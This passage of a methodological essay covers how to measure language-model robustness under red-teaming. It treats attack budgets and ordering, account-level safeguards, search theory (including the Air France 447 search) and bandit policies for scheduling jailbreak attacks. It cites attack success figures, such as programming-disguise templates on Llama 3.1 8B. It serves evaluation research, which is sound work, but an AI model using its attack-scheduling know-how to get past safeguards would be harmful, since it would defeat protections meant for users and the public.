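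A cap of one attack could have distorted the test substantially. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 89% under the first attack, 0% under the second and third, and 36% under the fourth. On another, the four attacks separately left 40%, 32%, 79% and 20% of the images correctly labelled, but only 18.5% survived all four, because different attacks broke different images. For 48 of 49 classifiers without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases.

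A score that does not depend on order can still miss weaknesses. Each of AutoAttack's four attacks has its own limit, such as 100 optimisation steps or 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the strongest possible one. Classifiers with random components needed a different rule. For each image, AutoAttack used the attack that did best on average over five runs, so repetition alone did not make these classifiers look weaker.

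The same approach works for language models when an attack has few templates. He et al. tested three attacks that consist of five or eight fixed templates, running each template once at temperature 0. A budget larger than the number of templates would therefore not change the success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, one template of an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench goals, and all eight succeeded on 95.5%. They ran the templates in their original order, so under a cap of one to seven templates, the score would depend on the order in which the attack's designers had listed them.

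A tester who can't run all of a larger library loses this protection against order effects, and an open-ended search has no complete library to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, an automated search that explores many unproductive paths by design. It reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. In areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, yet a persistent search could find a working path in most scenarios. The second measure resembles AutoAttack's rule, but an untried path might have worked in a scenario that Shade did not break.

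### What a random order repairs

A tester who cannot run every attack can randomize the order, which keeps their preferences from affecting the score. In the four-attack example with a cap of two, the score then averages 35%.

Drawing a fresh attack order for each goal is better than drawing one order for the whole test. With a single order, the tester tries the same two attacks on every goal, and the choice of pair alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, no matter how many goals the test includes. With fresh orders, the total random error is about 5 points for 100 goals and shrinks as the tester adds more goals.

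Randomising the attack order still gives a score below the 59% that the whole library would achieve. It also makes the score depend on how many poor attacks the library contains. If the tester adds four attacks that never work, the random-order score falls from 35% to 18%, although the target is no more robust and the best order still gives 52%.

A random order can also hide a difference between two targets. Suppose each of the four original attacks succeeds with probability 0.20 on a second target. Every order then gives 36% at a cap of two, and the whole library gives 59%, so the two targets would look about equally robust in a random-order test. An attacker who knew which attacks worked best would reach 52% of the goals on the first target but only 36% on the second. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the random-order and best-order rates belong to different threat models, because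 the attackers have different information.

### Targets that keep state

In the cases so far, each attempt leaves the target unchanged. If earlier attempts change the target, order can affect the score even when the tester runs the whole library.

One way attack order changes the score is through conversation history. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how an earlier turn affects whether a model grants a small request. When the earlier turn was a related harmless request that the model had answered, compliance fell on all nine models tested. When it was an unrelated request that the model had refused, compliance fell on seven models but rose on the two largest Opus models from Anthropic. On Opus 5, it rose by 14 to 20 percentage points, depending on how the researchers paired the requests. Compliance was higher on every model when the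 refused request was a larger one that made the small request look like a concession. The study had no unrelated harmless turn for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of a refusal from that of a change of subject.

A tester can prevent this by starting a new conversation for each attempt, as He and colleagues do. In their tests, an attack may use earlier responses to write its next prompt, but the target sees only that prompt. However, a new conversation does not reset the account. According to an OpenAI help page, many recent requests flagged as potentially risky in cybersecurity or biology can trigger extra checks. These checks may temporarily apply to every request from the account to certain GPT-5.6 models, including requests on other subjects, and new risky activity can extend the period.

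Providers may also cut off access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a user or a whole organisation can temporarily lose access to some models if suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the reasons for banning an account. If an account in the four-attack example lost access after two failures, a tester who had planned to run all four attacks would again get 52% with the best order and 14.5% with the worst.

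Milder measures can make order matter even among the attacks the tester runs. Suppose the 0.20 attack triggers extra checks that halve any later attack's chance of success, while the 0.40 attack triggers none. If the 0.40 attack runs first, the pair succeeds on 52% of the goals, as before. If it runs second, its chance of success falls to 0.20, and the pair succeeds on only 36%.

Account state also carries over from one goal to the next, so goals late in the list may face a stricter target than early ones. The order of goals can therefore affect the score even if each has its own budget. OpenAI offers approved security professionals and biology researchers access meant to reduce this friction, so results from those accounts may overstate what someone with an ordinary account could achieve.

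### Goals that share a budget

When all goals share one query budget, their order matters even if the target keeps no state. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem for image classifiers. The attacker has a large pool of images and wants to turn as many as possible into adversarial examples with a limited total number of queries.

The number of queries needed per image varied widely. In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the easiest tenth of the images that needed a search took about 1,500 queries each on average, compared with an average of about 14,800 over all the images. An attacker who could identify the easy images in advance would save most of the query budget.

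Suya and colleagues ordered their attacks in two phases. In the first, the attacker prepares altered images using local models, which requires no queries to the target, then tries each image on the target once, starting with those that were easiest to alter on the local models. In the second phase, the attacker runs a long search on the remaining images, starting with those whose first query brought the target closest to the desired mistake.

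On a classifier trained to resist attacks, this method needed 20 queries on average for the first 10 successes among 1,000 images. An attacker who took the images in random order and finished each search before starting the next needed 24,054 queries. For 100 successes, this method averaged 826 queries and the random-order attacker averaged 251,917.

Most of the reduction in queries needed for the first 10 successes came from trying every image once before starting any long search. Even with the images in random order, single tries produced 10 successes after about 101 queries, and ranking the images reduced this to 20. A red team with a total budget must also decide which goals to try first, and whether to try each one briefly or work on one until it succeeds. Once the budget covers the full search on every image, their order no longer affects the number of successes.

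Ranking goals helps only if the attacker has information that predicts how many queries each goal will take. When Suya and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier without using local models, they ranked the original photographs by how close the classifier already was to making the desired mistake on each one. With this ranking, the first success took about 32,500 queries on average, compared with 22,200 in random order. The ranking did help with larger budgets, reducing the number of queries needed for ten successes from about 421,000 to 258,000.

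Goal order can affect the score if the search policy learns from earlier goals, even when each goal has its own cap and the target keeps no state. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* ran its learning policies on five orders of the same goals, and the success rate at five attempts varied by up to 8 percentage points.

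## What search theory says about order and about failed searches

Choosing which attacks to run under a cap is a case of the older problem of dividing limited effort when looking for something whose location is uncertain. Search theory, the branch of operations research that studies this problem, came out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Richardson's *Search Theory* traces it to the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. The Navy published Koopman's work on search in 1946, according to INFORMS's *Who Was Bernard Koopman?*. Lawrence Stone, who had helped in the 1968 search for the lost submarine Scorpion, brought the field together in his 1975 textbook *Theory of Optimal Search*, according to INFORMS's *Lawrence D. Stone*. The theory gives red teams a rule for choosing what to try next and a formula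 for updating their beliefs after a search finds nothing.

### One object in several boxes

In the simplest problem, a single object lies in one of several boxes. Box j contains it with probability p(j), and each look into box j costs c(j). A look can miss, so q(j) is the chance that one look into box j finds the object if it is there. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, sets out the solution that David Blackwell and W. L. Black found independently in the 1960s. Before each look, the searcher calculates for every box

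p′(j) × q(j) / c(j)

and opens the box with the highest value. Here p′(j) is the probability that the object is in box j, updated for all the looks that have failed so far. The ratio is the chance that the next look succeeds, per unit of cost.

Suppose an object is in box 1 with probability 0.6 and in box 2 with probability 0.4, and every look takes the same effort. If the object is in the box being searched, a look finds it 50% of the time in box 1 and 90% of the time in box 2. The searcher should open box 2 first, even though the object is more likely to be in box 1, because the chance of finding it on the first look is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in box 2 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in box 1. If that look fails, the probability that the object is in box 2 falls from 40% to about 6%, and the next four looks should all be in box 1.

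Swapping two consecutive looks shows why the rule works. Suppose look X finds the object with overall probability x and costs c, while look Y finds it with overall probability y and costs d. Making look X first saves the cost of Y whenever X succeeds, an expected saving of x × d. Making look Y first saves y × c. So X should come first if x × d is larger than y × c, or equivalently if x/c is larger than y/d. Any sequence that breaks this order contains two consecutive looks that the searcher could swap to lower the expected cost. The searcher can always follow this order, because each further look into a box has a smaller chance of success than the one before.

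The rule minimises the expected cost of finding the object, whereas a red team with a cap wants the highest chance of success within a fixed budget. Milton Chew showed that the rule also achieves this when all looks cost the same, for any number of looks. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, extended the result to unequal costs, provided that the budget runs out exactly at the end of a look, or that the searcher can make only part of the last look or decide at random whether to make it.

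Without that condition, the searcher faces a knapsack problem, which means packing a bag of limited size with items of different sizes and values. Packing the item with the best value for its size first may leave a gap that nothing else fits. Kadane shows that the loss from choosing looks this way can't exceed what a partial last look would have added, so it is usually small if each look uses little of the budget.

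Kadane also observes that the solution to the budget problem is a set of looks, while the solution to the expected-cost problem is a sequence. Similarly, for static attacks, ASR@B depends only on which attacks are tried within the cap, not on their order.

A searcher who may give up can still use the ratio. According to *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, if the reward is the same wherever the object turns up, an optimal strategy always either opens a box with the highest ratio or stops.

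These results take the probabilities as given. Hong (2023), *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, points out that an optimal plan maximises the chance of success according to the searcher's own beliefs, which may differ from the true chance. In one example, there are two areas, and y units of effort in the area that holds the object find it with probability 1 − e^(−y). A searcher with two units of effort who thinks the object is 80% likely to be in the first area should use about 1.7 units there and 0.3 in the second. This searcher expects to succeed 71% of the time, but the true chance is 82% if the object is in the first area and 26% if it is in the second. A tester who ranks attacks by their record on older models takes the same risk, since the new target may be weak somewhere else.

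### Independent attacks with different costs

When a search of one box fails, the object becomes more likely to be in each of the other boxes, because it is in exactly one box. More than one attack on a goal can succeed, however, and if attacks succeed independently, one attack's failure does not change the others' chances.

The best order nevertheless has the same form. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews the general problem of running costly tests one at a time until the answer is clear. If the tests are independent and a single positive result settles the matter, the cheapest order on average runs them by increasing cost divided by probability of success. With two attacks, A and B, running A first has an expected cost of

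c(A) + [1 − p(A)] × c(B)

because the tester pays for B only if A fails. Running B first costs c(B) + [1 − p(B)] × c(A). Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first if p(A)/c(A) is larger than p(B)/c(B).

Suppose attack A succeeds with probability 0.5 and takes 10 queries, perhaps because it needs a long conversation, while attack B succeeds with probability 0.2 and takes 1. B has the higher ratio of success probability to queries, 0.2 against 0.05. Running B first takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 queries per goal on average, and running A first takes 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5. Without a cap on queries, both orders succeed on 60% of the goals.

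With a cap of 10 queries per goal, a tester who starts with B has 9 left, which is too few to run A, and reaches 20% of the goals. A tester who starts with A reaches 50%. The order that uses fewer queries on average therefore produces the lower success rate. This is the simplest case of the knapsack difficulty, and a cap of 11 would remove it.

The result changes again if the tester pools the same money across all goals. If there are many goals and the pool holds 10 per goal, trying B first costs 9 per goal on average, so the money covers the whole list and the tester reaches 60%. Trying A first costs 10.5 per goal on average, so the money runs out after about 95% of the list and the tester reaches 57%.

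| Budget | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60% | 60% |
| Cap of 10 for each goal | 50% | 20% |
| Pool averaging 10 per goal | 57% | 60% |

The conflict arises because some attacks use more of the budget than others. When every attack counts as one attempt, the ratio is the success probability, and running the strongest attacks first is best at every cap, as in the library of four attacks. Tests that count attempts therefore avoid the knapsack problem, but they treat a long conversation attack and a single prompt as requiring equal resources if each counts as one attempt.

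When independent attacks need different numbers of queries and each goal has a query cap, the tester has to pick the set of attacks that fits within the cap and has the smallest product of failure probabilities. A computer can check every set in a small library of attacks. The success probabilities are harder to obtain, and a tester who has to learn them during the test faces a bandit problem.

### Attacks that reach the same goals

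Attacks built on similar ideas tend to work on the same goals, which makes individual success rates a poor guide to order. Suppose a test has ten goals and allows two attacks per goal. Attack A works on goals 1 to 5, attack B on goals 1 to 4, and attack C on goals 6 to 8. A tester who ranks attacks by individual success runs A and B, which together reach five goals. A greedy tester also starts with A, but then picks C because it works on the most goals not yet reached, bringing the total to eight. ASR@2 is 50% with the first method and 80% with the second, on the same target with the same attack library.

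B succeeds on 40% of the ten goals and C on 30%. But on the five goals where A fails, B never works and C works on three. A tester should therefore rank the remaining attacks by their chance of success given that the earlier ones failed. This chance corresponds to the updated probability p′ in the box problem.

This task is the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many items as possible. According to Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the greedy method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best choice would cover. No efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

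To prove the guarantee, suppose the best k attacks reach G goals. At any point, those k attacks together could close the gap between G and the number reached so far, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice adds at least as many goals as that attack would, so after k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × G, which is less than G/e. The guarantee is better for small caps, at 75% of the best possible number with two attacks and 67% with five. It holds at every cap along a single greedy order, since the first k choices do not depend on where the tester will stop.

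Greedy choice does not always find the best set of attacks. Suppose attack D reaches goals 1 to 4, E reaches goals 5 to 8, and F reaches goals 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. If only two attacks are allowed, greedy choice selects F and then E, which together reach seven goals, while D and E together reach all eight.

The computational limit hardly matters for libraries of the size that red teams have used, since a computer can check every set of five attacks from a library of 30. The larger difficulty is that the calculation needs a table showing which attack reaches which goal. Building that table for the target means running the whole library on it, which the cap was supposed to avoid. In practice the table has to come from other models or other goals. The guarantee applies only to the data in the table, so an order that worked well on an old model may cover a new one badly. The guarantee also compares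 the chosen set only with the best set from the same library, so it gives no information about weaknesses that no attack in the library can reach.

If the tester cares about the number of attempts rather than a cap, the matching problem is min-sum set cover, which means finding the order that minimises the average position at which each item is first covered. In the example with A, B and C, the order A, C, B reaches each of the eight reachable goals after an average of 1.4 attempts, compared with 1.75 for A, B, C. Feige reports that the greedy order's average is at most four times that of the best order, and that no efficient method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) still describes the factor of four as the best possible. Ünlüyurt cites the same factor for an approximate solution when tests have different costs, their results depend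 on one another, and one positive result is enough.

### When some finds are worth more than others

So far every success has counted the same, but a tester who wants the most severe response, as graded by the judge, also has to weigh how severe each result might be. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a problem of this kind. A searcher, called Pandora, faces closed boxes with unknown rewards and pays a fee to open each one. She can stop at any point and keep the best reward found so far.

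Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and paying to open that one box. Without discounting for time, it is the number z that solves

c = expected value of max(reward − z, 0)

where c is the fee. Pandora should open boxes from the highest reservation price down, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

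The resulting order can be surprising. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a simplified version of Weitzman's example. A safe box costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal probability. A risky box costs 20 and holds 240 with probability 0.2 or nothing. The safe box has the higher average reward and the lower fee, but its reservation price is 70, compared with 140 for the risky box. Opening the risky box first is worth 78 on average, while opening the safe box first is worth 75. The risky box is worth opening first because finding 240 would end the search, and the safe box is still available if it turns out to be empty.

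If every box is either empty or contains the same reward, Weitzman's rule simplifies to opening the box with the highest probability of success per unit of cost first. Ranking attacks by severity therefore gives a different order from ranking them by success rate only if some attacks tend to produce more severe responses than others.

Weitzman's rule assumes that Pandora knows the distribution of rewards in every box, that the boxes are independent, that she can go back to any earlier reward, and that she can open as many boxes as she likes. Weitzman points out that the rule can fail if she may open only some of the boxes, as is the case for a tester with a cap. In the example, a searcher who may open just one box should choose the safe one, which is worth 62.5 after the fee, compared with 28 for the risky one.

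Overlap between attacks breaks the independence assumption. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) handles this by using what each opened box reveals to recalculate all the reservation prices. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the goal is to minimise total cost, a generalised form of the rule stays within a constant factor of the best order fixed in advance. When the goal is to maximise reward minus fees, no efficient method can guarantee this unless P = NP.

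### What a search that finds nothing shows

Search theory treats a failed search as evidence whose strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let v be the probability, before the test, that the target has a certain weakness. Let D be the *detection probability*, the chance that the whole search finds the weakness, given that it exists. The search can come up empty in two ways. Either the weakness does not exist, which has probability 1 − v, or it exists and the search misses it, which has probability v(1 − D). Together these make 1 − vD, so the probability that the weakness exists after a failed search is

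v(1 − D) / (1 − vD)

With v = 0.5, a failed search with D = 0.9 lowers the probability to 9%, while one with D = 0.3 lowers it only to 41%.

| Probability before the search | After a failed search with D = 0.3 | After a failed search with D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

A failed search multiplies the odds, meaning the probability that the weakness exists divided by the probability that it doesn't, by 1 − D, whatever their starting value. Lowering the probability from 50% to 1% takes a failed search with a D of about 0.99.

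Budget and attack order both affect this calculation through D. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of exposing a weakness that exists, D is 5% for five attempts and 63% for a hundred. Starting from even odds that the weakness exists, five failures lower the probability to 49% and a hundred lower it to 27%.

The order of attacks can matter as much as the query budget. Suppose a target has a 50% chance of having a weakness and, if it does, exactly one attack in a library of 30 exploits it and always works. If the weakness exists, five attacks in random order will include the right one 17% of the time, so after five failures there is still a 45% chance that the weakness exists. If testers instead use experience with similar models to order the attacks, and this puts the right one among the first five 80% of the time, five failures lower the chance of a weakness to 17%. Readers can't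 distinguish these two cases if a report says only that five attempts failed.

The same two quantities explain the bias in a success rate above zero. Take an attacker with stated resources, and let v now be the share of goals that this attacker would reach. If D is the average chance that the test reaches one of those goals, and the test reaches no others, the expected result is

ASR@B = v × D

If an attacker could reach a share v of the goals, and the search finds a working attack for a fraction D of those, the measured success rate is vD. A measured rate of 20% then means the attacker could reach 22% of the goals if D is 0.9, or 67% if D is 0.3. The measured rate understates the share the attacker could reach by v(1 − D).

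### The search for Air France 447

A wrong value of D helped prolong one well-documented search. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. The French accident investigators, the BEA, calculated that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and spring 2010 concentrated on other areas and also failed. In July 2010 the BEA asked a team of analysts that included Lawrence Stone to work out where the wreck probably was, taking all the failed searches into account.

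*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how to account for failed searches. The team drew 75,000 possible locations from a prior distribution and multiplied the weight of each by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there. Rescaling the weights then shifted probability from locations that the searches had covered well to the rest.

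For the acoustic search, the team needed to estimate the chance that a ship passing close enough would have heard at least one of the two beacons. They set the sensors' detection probability no higher than 0.9 because estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' judgement had proved optimistic in earlier searches. Data from past crashes suggested that a beacon survives the impact 80% of the time. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was therefore 0.92 if the two survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. The team used a weighted average of 0.77, so a location within range of one of the ships' tracks kept 23% of its weight.

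But they doubted the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had. The next search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, on 3 April 2011. It lay in a high-probability area of the second map, in waters that the ships had covered thoroughly two years earlier. The BEA later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal. Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed, in which case the true detection probability of the acoustic search was close to zero.

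Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, confirms that the acoustic search had covered the wreck's location and would very probably have found working beacons. Welsh had noted in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the final search would have missed the wreck if its planners had ruled out the area as already searched. A single case can't show how often such errors happen, but the two maps differed only in their assumption about the beacons, so comparing them shows how much the map depends on D.

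The gap between 0.92 and 0.72 comes entirely from whether the two beacons could fail for a common reason. If a crash silences both, more passes by a listening ship won't help. A red team's attempts can also fail together, for instance because the judge overlooks a kind of harmful response, or because every attack in the library relies on a trick the developer has already blocked. Multiplying the miss chances of the separate attempts then makes D far too high.

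To allow for such failures, Stone and colleagues assigned a 70% probability that the aircraft search for floating debris had been ineffective for unknown reasons. The aircraft had searched for almost six days before finding any debris, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as assumed. A red team that believes D is 0.9 could likewise allow a 30% chance that something made the whole test ineffective, which gives an overall D of 0.63. A test that finds no weakness then lowers a 50% probability of one to 27% rather than 9%.

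### How far the analogy holds

Red teams rarely know D, which is the largest difference between a red-team test and a sea search. Hong's theory assumes that the detection function comes from physical laws or repeated testing, and the crews searching for the aircraft could see their sonar picking up objects as small as oil drums. A red team could check its search similarly by running it on models with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds. This would estimate D for weaknesses like the known ones, and the estimate would be too high for unknown weaknesses that are harder to find.

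The prior probability v is also a matter of judgement. A tester who can defend an estimate of D but not of v can still report the factor 1 − D, and readers can multiply their own prior odds by it.

Models also have many weaknesses, whereas there was only one wreck. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of finding each weakness, independently. It will find nothing 90% of the time if the model has one weakness, but only about 12% of the time if it has twenty. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a failed search lowers the probability of twenty weaknesses from 50% to about 12%. Finding nothing is much better evidence against widespread weakness than against one rare flaw, and one rare flaw can be enough to cause some harms.

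The box problem ends when the search finds something, but a red team may want to know what other weaknesses exist. Lidbetter notes that little is known about searching for several objects when a look can miss. The ratio rule is therefore a sound guide to reaching one goal once, but its proof does not cover a test meant to find as many separate weaknesses as possible.

The two settings also differ in how a failure changes the odds for the remaining options. Finding one box empty raises the probability that the object is in each of the others. When an attack fails, the goal is more likely to be a hard one, so the remaining attacks may be less likely to succeed. A tester who applied the box formula unchanged would overestimate the untried attacks' chances of success.

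Unlike the sea, a developer can respond to the search plan if they know which attacks a standard test runs first. Lidbetter's review covers games in which someone hides the object on purpose. Suppose there are 30 identical boxes, and looking in the right one always finds the object. A hider who knows the searcher's order will use the last box, so the search takes 30 looks. A searcher who picks the order at random needs 15.5 looks on average, wherever the object is. Similarly, if a developer blocks the first five attacks of a fixed public order, a test capped at five attacks will measure a 0% success rate, even if the other 25 attacks work. If the order were random and secret, the first attack would succeed against that model five times out of six.

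## Attackers that learn which attacks work

Search theory's rules assume that each attack's chance of success is known. A red team testing a new model usually has to estimate those chances during the test, using the same limited attempts that measure robustness. Trying an unfamiliar attack gives the team information, but it uses an attempt that might have succeeded with an attack that already seems to work. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In the original example, a gambler with a limited number of coins has to choose among machines with unknown payout rates.

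In a red-team test, the attacks in the library are the machines, and the reward for an attempt is 1 if the judge marks it as a success and 0 if not. In the simplest version, the tester makes one attempt on each goal, so an attack's average reward is its success rate across the goals it was tried on. The tester never learns what the other attacks would have achieved on those goals.

*Regret* is the number of successes an attacker can expect to lose by not knowing the best attack in advance. It equals the expected number of successes from using the best attack on every attempt, minus the expected number from the search policy. If the best attack works 40% of the time, 500 attempts with it produce 200 successes on average, so a policy that averages 150 has a regret of 50.

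### An upper-confidence-bound rule

A well-known policy is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The tester first tries every attack once. From then on, the tester calculates an index for each attack j and uses the attack with the highest one:

index(j) = average reward of j so far + √( 2 ln n / n(j) )

Here n is the number of attempts so far and n(j) is the number that used attack j. The second term is a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as attack j is used more. The tester can therefore choose an attack next either because it has done well or because they know little about it.

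Suppose that after 100 attempts, attack A has succeeded 12 times in 40 and attack B twice in 10. A's index is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 and B's is 0.20 + 0.96 = 1.16, so the tester tries B despite its lower success rate. If B fails, its index drops to about 1.10 while A's hardly changes, so the tester tries B again.

Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 after n attempts is at most

8 × the sum of ln(n) / Δ(j) over all inferior attacks, plus a term that does not grow with n

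where Δ(j) is the gap between the best attack's success rate and that of attack j. The bound holds for any success rates and any n, but for a small test it is too loose to be informative. With one attack at 40%, 29 attacks at 5% and 500 attempts, it allows a regret of more than 4,100 successes, although a tester who used only the weak attacks would lose just 175.

UCB1 also learns slowly at this scale. After 500 attempts in total, an attack that has been tried 17 times still has a margin of 0.86, which is larger than the difference between any two attacks in the example. The best attack would get roughly 43 of the 500 attempts and each of the others about 16, which would produce about 40 successes, compared with 31 for choosing at random. Auer and colleagues also tried a version whose margin depends on how much an attack's results vary. It did substantially better in nearly all their experiments,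 but they could not prove a bound for it.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a margin. The tester describes their beliefs about each attack's success rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β work like counts of successes and failures. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* gives a version for a test with a cap of five attempts per goal:

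1. Before the test, set α = κp + ε and β = κ(1 − p) + ε for each attack, where p is its success rate in earlier tests. The paper uses κ = 5 and ε = 1.
2. Before each goal, draw one random value from every attack's distribution and sort the attacks from the highest draw to the lowest.
3. Run the first five attacks in that order, stopping at the first success.
4. Add 1 to α for the attack that succeeded and 1 to β for each attack that failed. Leave the untried attacks unchanged.

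An attack with an earlier success rate of 60% starts with α = 4 and β = 3, and one with an earlier rate of 20% starts with α = 2 and β = 5. The second attack gets the higher draw about 12% of the time. If the first attack then fails on three goals, its β rises to 6, and the second attack gets the higher draw about 29% of the time. The tester tries uncertain attacks often and clearly inferior ones rarely, without having to set a margin.

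### Learning from a list that ends at the first success

A tester with several attempts per goal chooses a list of attacks rather than a single one. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) studies the same structure in web search, where a user reads down a list of results and clicks the first attractive one. The reward is 1 if any result in the list is attractive, so the average reward over many lists corresponds to ASR@B over many goals.

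The order of the list does not affect the reward, but it affects what the learner finds out, because the learner does not see the results for items after the first success. It learns more about the chosen items if the least promising come first. In a simulation with 16 items, lists of eight and 100,000 rounds, putting the least promising items first instead of last cut one policy's regret from 149 to 60. A red team would need more attempts per goal to get this extra information.

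Kveton and colleagues assume that items succeed independently, which is false when attacks work on the same goals. An alternative, which they call ranked bandits, runs a separate bandit problem for each position in the list. Its solutions have the same 63% guarantee as greedy coverage, but it learns more slowly because every position needs its own data. In simulations with independent items, its regret was about three times that of their own method.

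### Many successes over a campaign

The policies so far aim for as many successes as possible in total. This suits a campaign in which every success counts and the attacker pays for learning along the way. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that some of this cost is unavoidable. For any policy that does well whatever the success rates happen to be, the expected number of attempts with an inferior attack is, for large n, at least about

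ln(n) / D, where D = p ln(p/p\*) + (1 − p) ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − p\*) ]

Here p is the success rate of the inferior attack and p\* is that of the best one. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly repeated attempts distinguish the two rates.

If an attack succeeds 20% of the time and the best attack succeeds 40% of the time, D is about 0.092, so a campaign of 500 attempts would need to use the weaker attack about 68 times. With 29 such attacks, the total is nearly 2,000 attempts, about four times the length of the campaign. The bound describes very long campaigns and does not strictly apply at 500 attempts, but it suggests that a test of that length ends while the policy is still learning. In a much longer campaign, learning takes up a small share of the attempts, since each doubling of the campaign's length adds only about eight attempts per inferior attack.

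### The best attack after a fixed budget

*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) studies a tester who has n attempts, must then name one attack, and is judged only on that attack's success rate. The paper compares this to a cosmetics company that can test freely before it sells anything, so only the quality of the final product matters. In a trial with severely ill patients, by contrast, each wrong treatment does harm, so total regret matters.

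A policy with low total regret explores too little to identify the best attack reliably. Over n attempts, it tries each inferior attack only about ln(n) times, so if the best attack happens to fail early on, the policy may rarely try it for a long time. The chance of naming the wrong attack can therefore fall as slowly as a power of n, whereas policies that explore more can make it fall exponentially.

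Audibert and colleagues propose one such policy, *successive rejects*. It divides the budget into phases, gives all surviving attacks the same number of attempts, and drops the attack with the lowest average at the end of each phase. With 30 attacks and 500 attempts, each attack gets five attempts before the first rejection, and the last two end up with 68 each. The tester doesn't have to set any parameters. (With only two attacks, splitting the budget evenly is already optimal.)

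The difficulty of the task depends on

H = the sum of 1/Δ(j)² over all inferior attacks

H is roughly the number of attempts needed to find the best attack. If the best attack succeeds 30% of the time and the other 29 each succeed 20% of the time, H is 2,900. The paper's simulations used budgets of this order, with 2,000 attempts for some sets of 20 options and 6,000 or 12,000 for a set of 30.

Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that not knowing H makes the task harder. For every policy, there is some problem where the chance of error is at least of the order of exp(−n / (H ln K)), where K is the number of attacks and the exponent also contains a constant. Many researchers had expected some policy to reach about exp(−n/H). Successive rejects matches the lower bound up to constants, so no policy could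 improve on it by much across all problems. The proof requires very large budgets, above roughly two million attempts for a library of 30, so it shows how the difficulty grows with the size of the library but gives no error rate for a test of 500 attempts.

Naming the wrong attack as the strongest matters little when the two success rates are close. If two attacks succeed 40% and 39% of the time, telling them apart takes very many attempts, but confusing them changes the named attack's success rate by only one percentage point. A large H caused by near-ties is therefore a much smaller problem for a developer who wants to know how well the strongest attack works than for one who wants to know which attack to block first.

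### One success

For some harms, an attacker needs only one success. A tester who works on one such goal and stops at the first success has only failures to learn from. If every attack starts with α = 1 and β = 1, an untried attack has an expected success rate of 1/2, one that has failed once has 1/3, and one that has failed twice has 1/4. The tester should therefore follow the ratio rule from the box problem and try every attack once before repeating any.

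When the judge grades severity and the tester wants the single worst response, the task becomes a max k-armed bandit problem, also called an extreme bandit problem. An ordinary bandit policy looks for the option with the highest average reward. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) describes the goal in the extreme version as finding the option with the heaviest tail, meaning the one most likely to produce extreme values.

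*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) shows with an example that there may be no single best option. To apply the example to attacks, suppose attack A always produces a response of severity 0.5, while attack B produces severity 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two attempts, the expected worst response has severity 0.50 if the tester uses A twice, 0.44 with B twice, and 0.63 with one of each. With three attempts, using B every time beats using A every time, so the better attack also depends on the budget.

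Nishihara and colleagues also proved that learning is not guaranteed to help. For any policy, there are reward distributions for which it repeatedly needs about K times as many attempts to match the best single option. Rotating through all K attacks does no worse than that, since one attempt in K goes to the best attack. The distributions in the proof are artificial, with ever rarer and more extreme values spread over the options at random. Better results are possible under more favourable assumptions. Earlier work had found policies that do nearly as well as the best single option when the distributions' tails have a known general shape.

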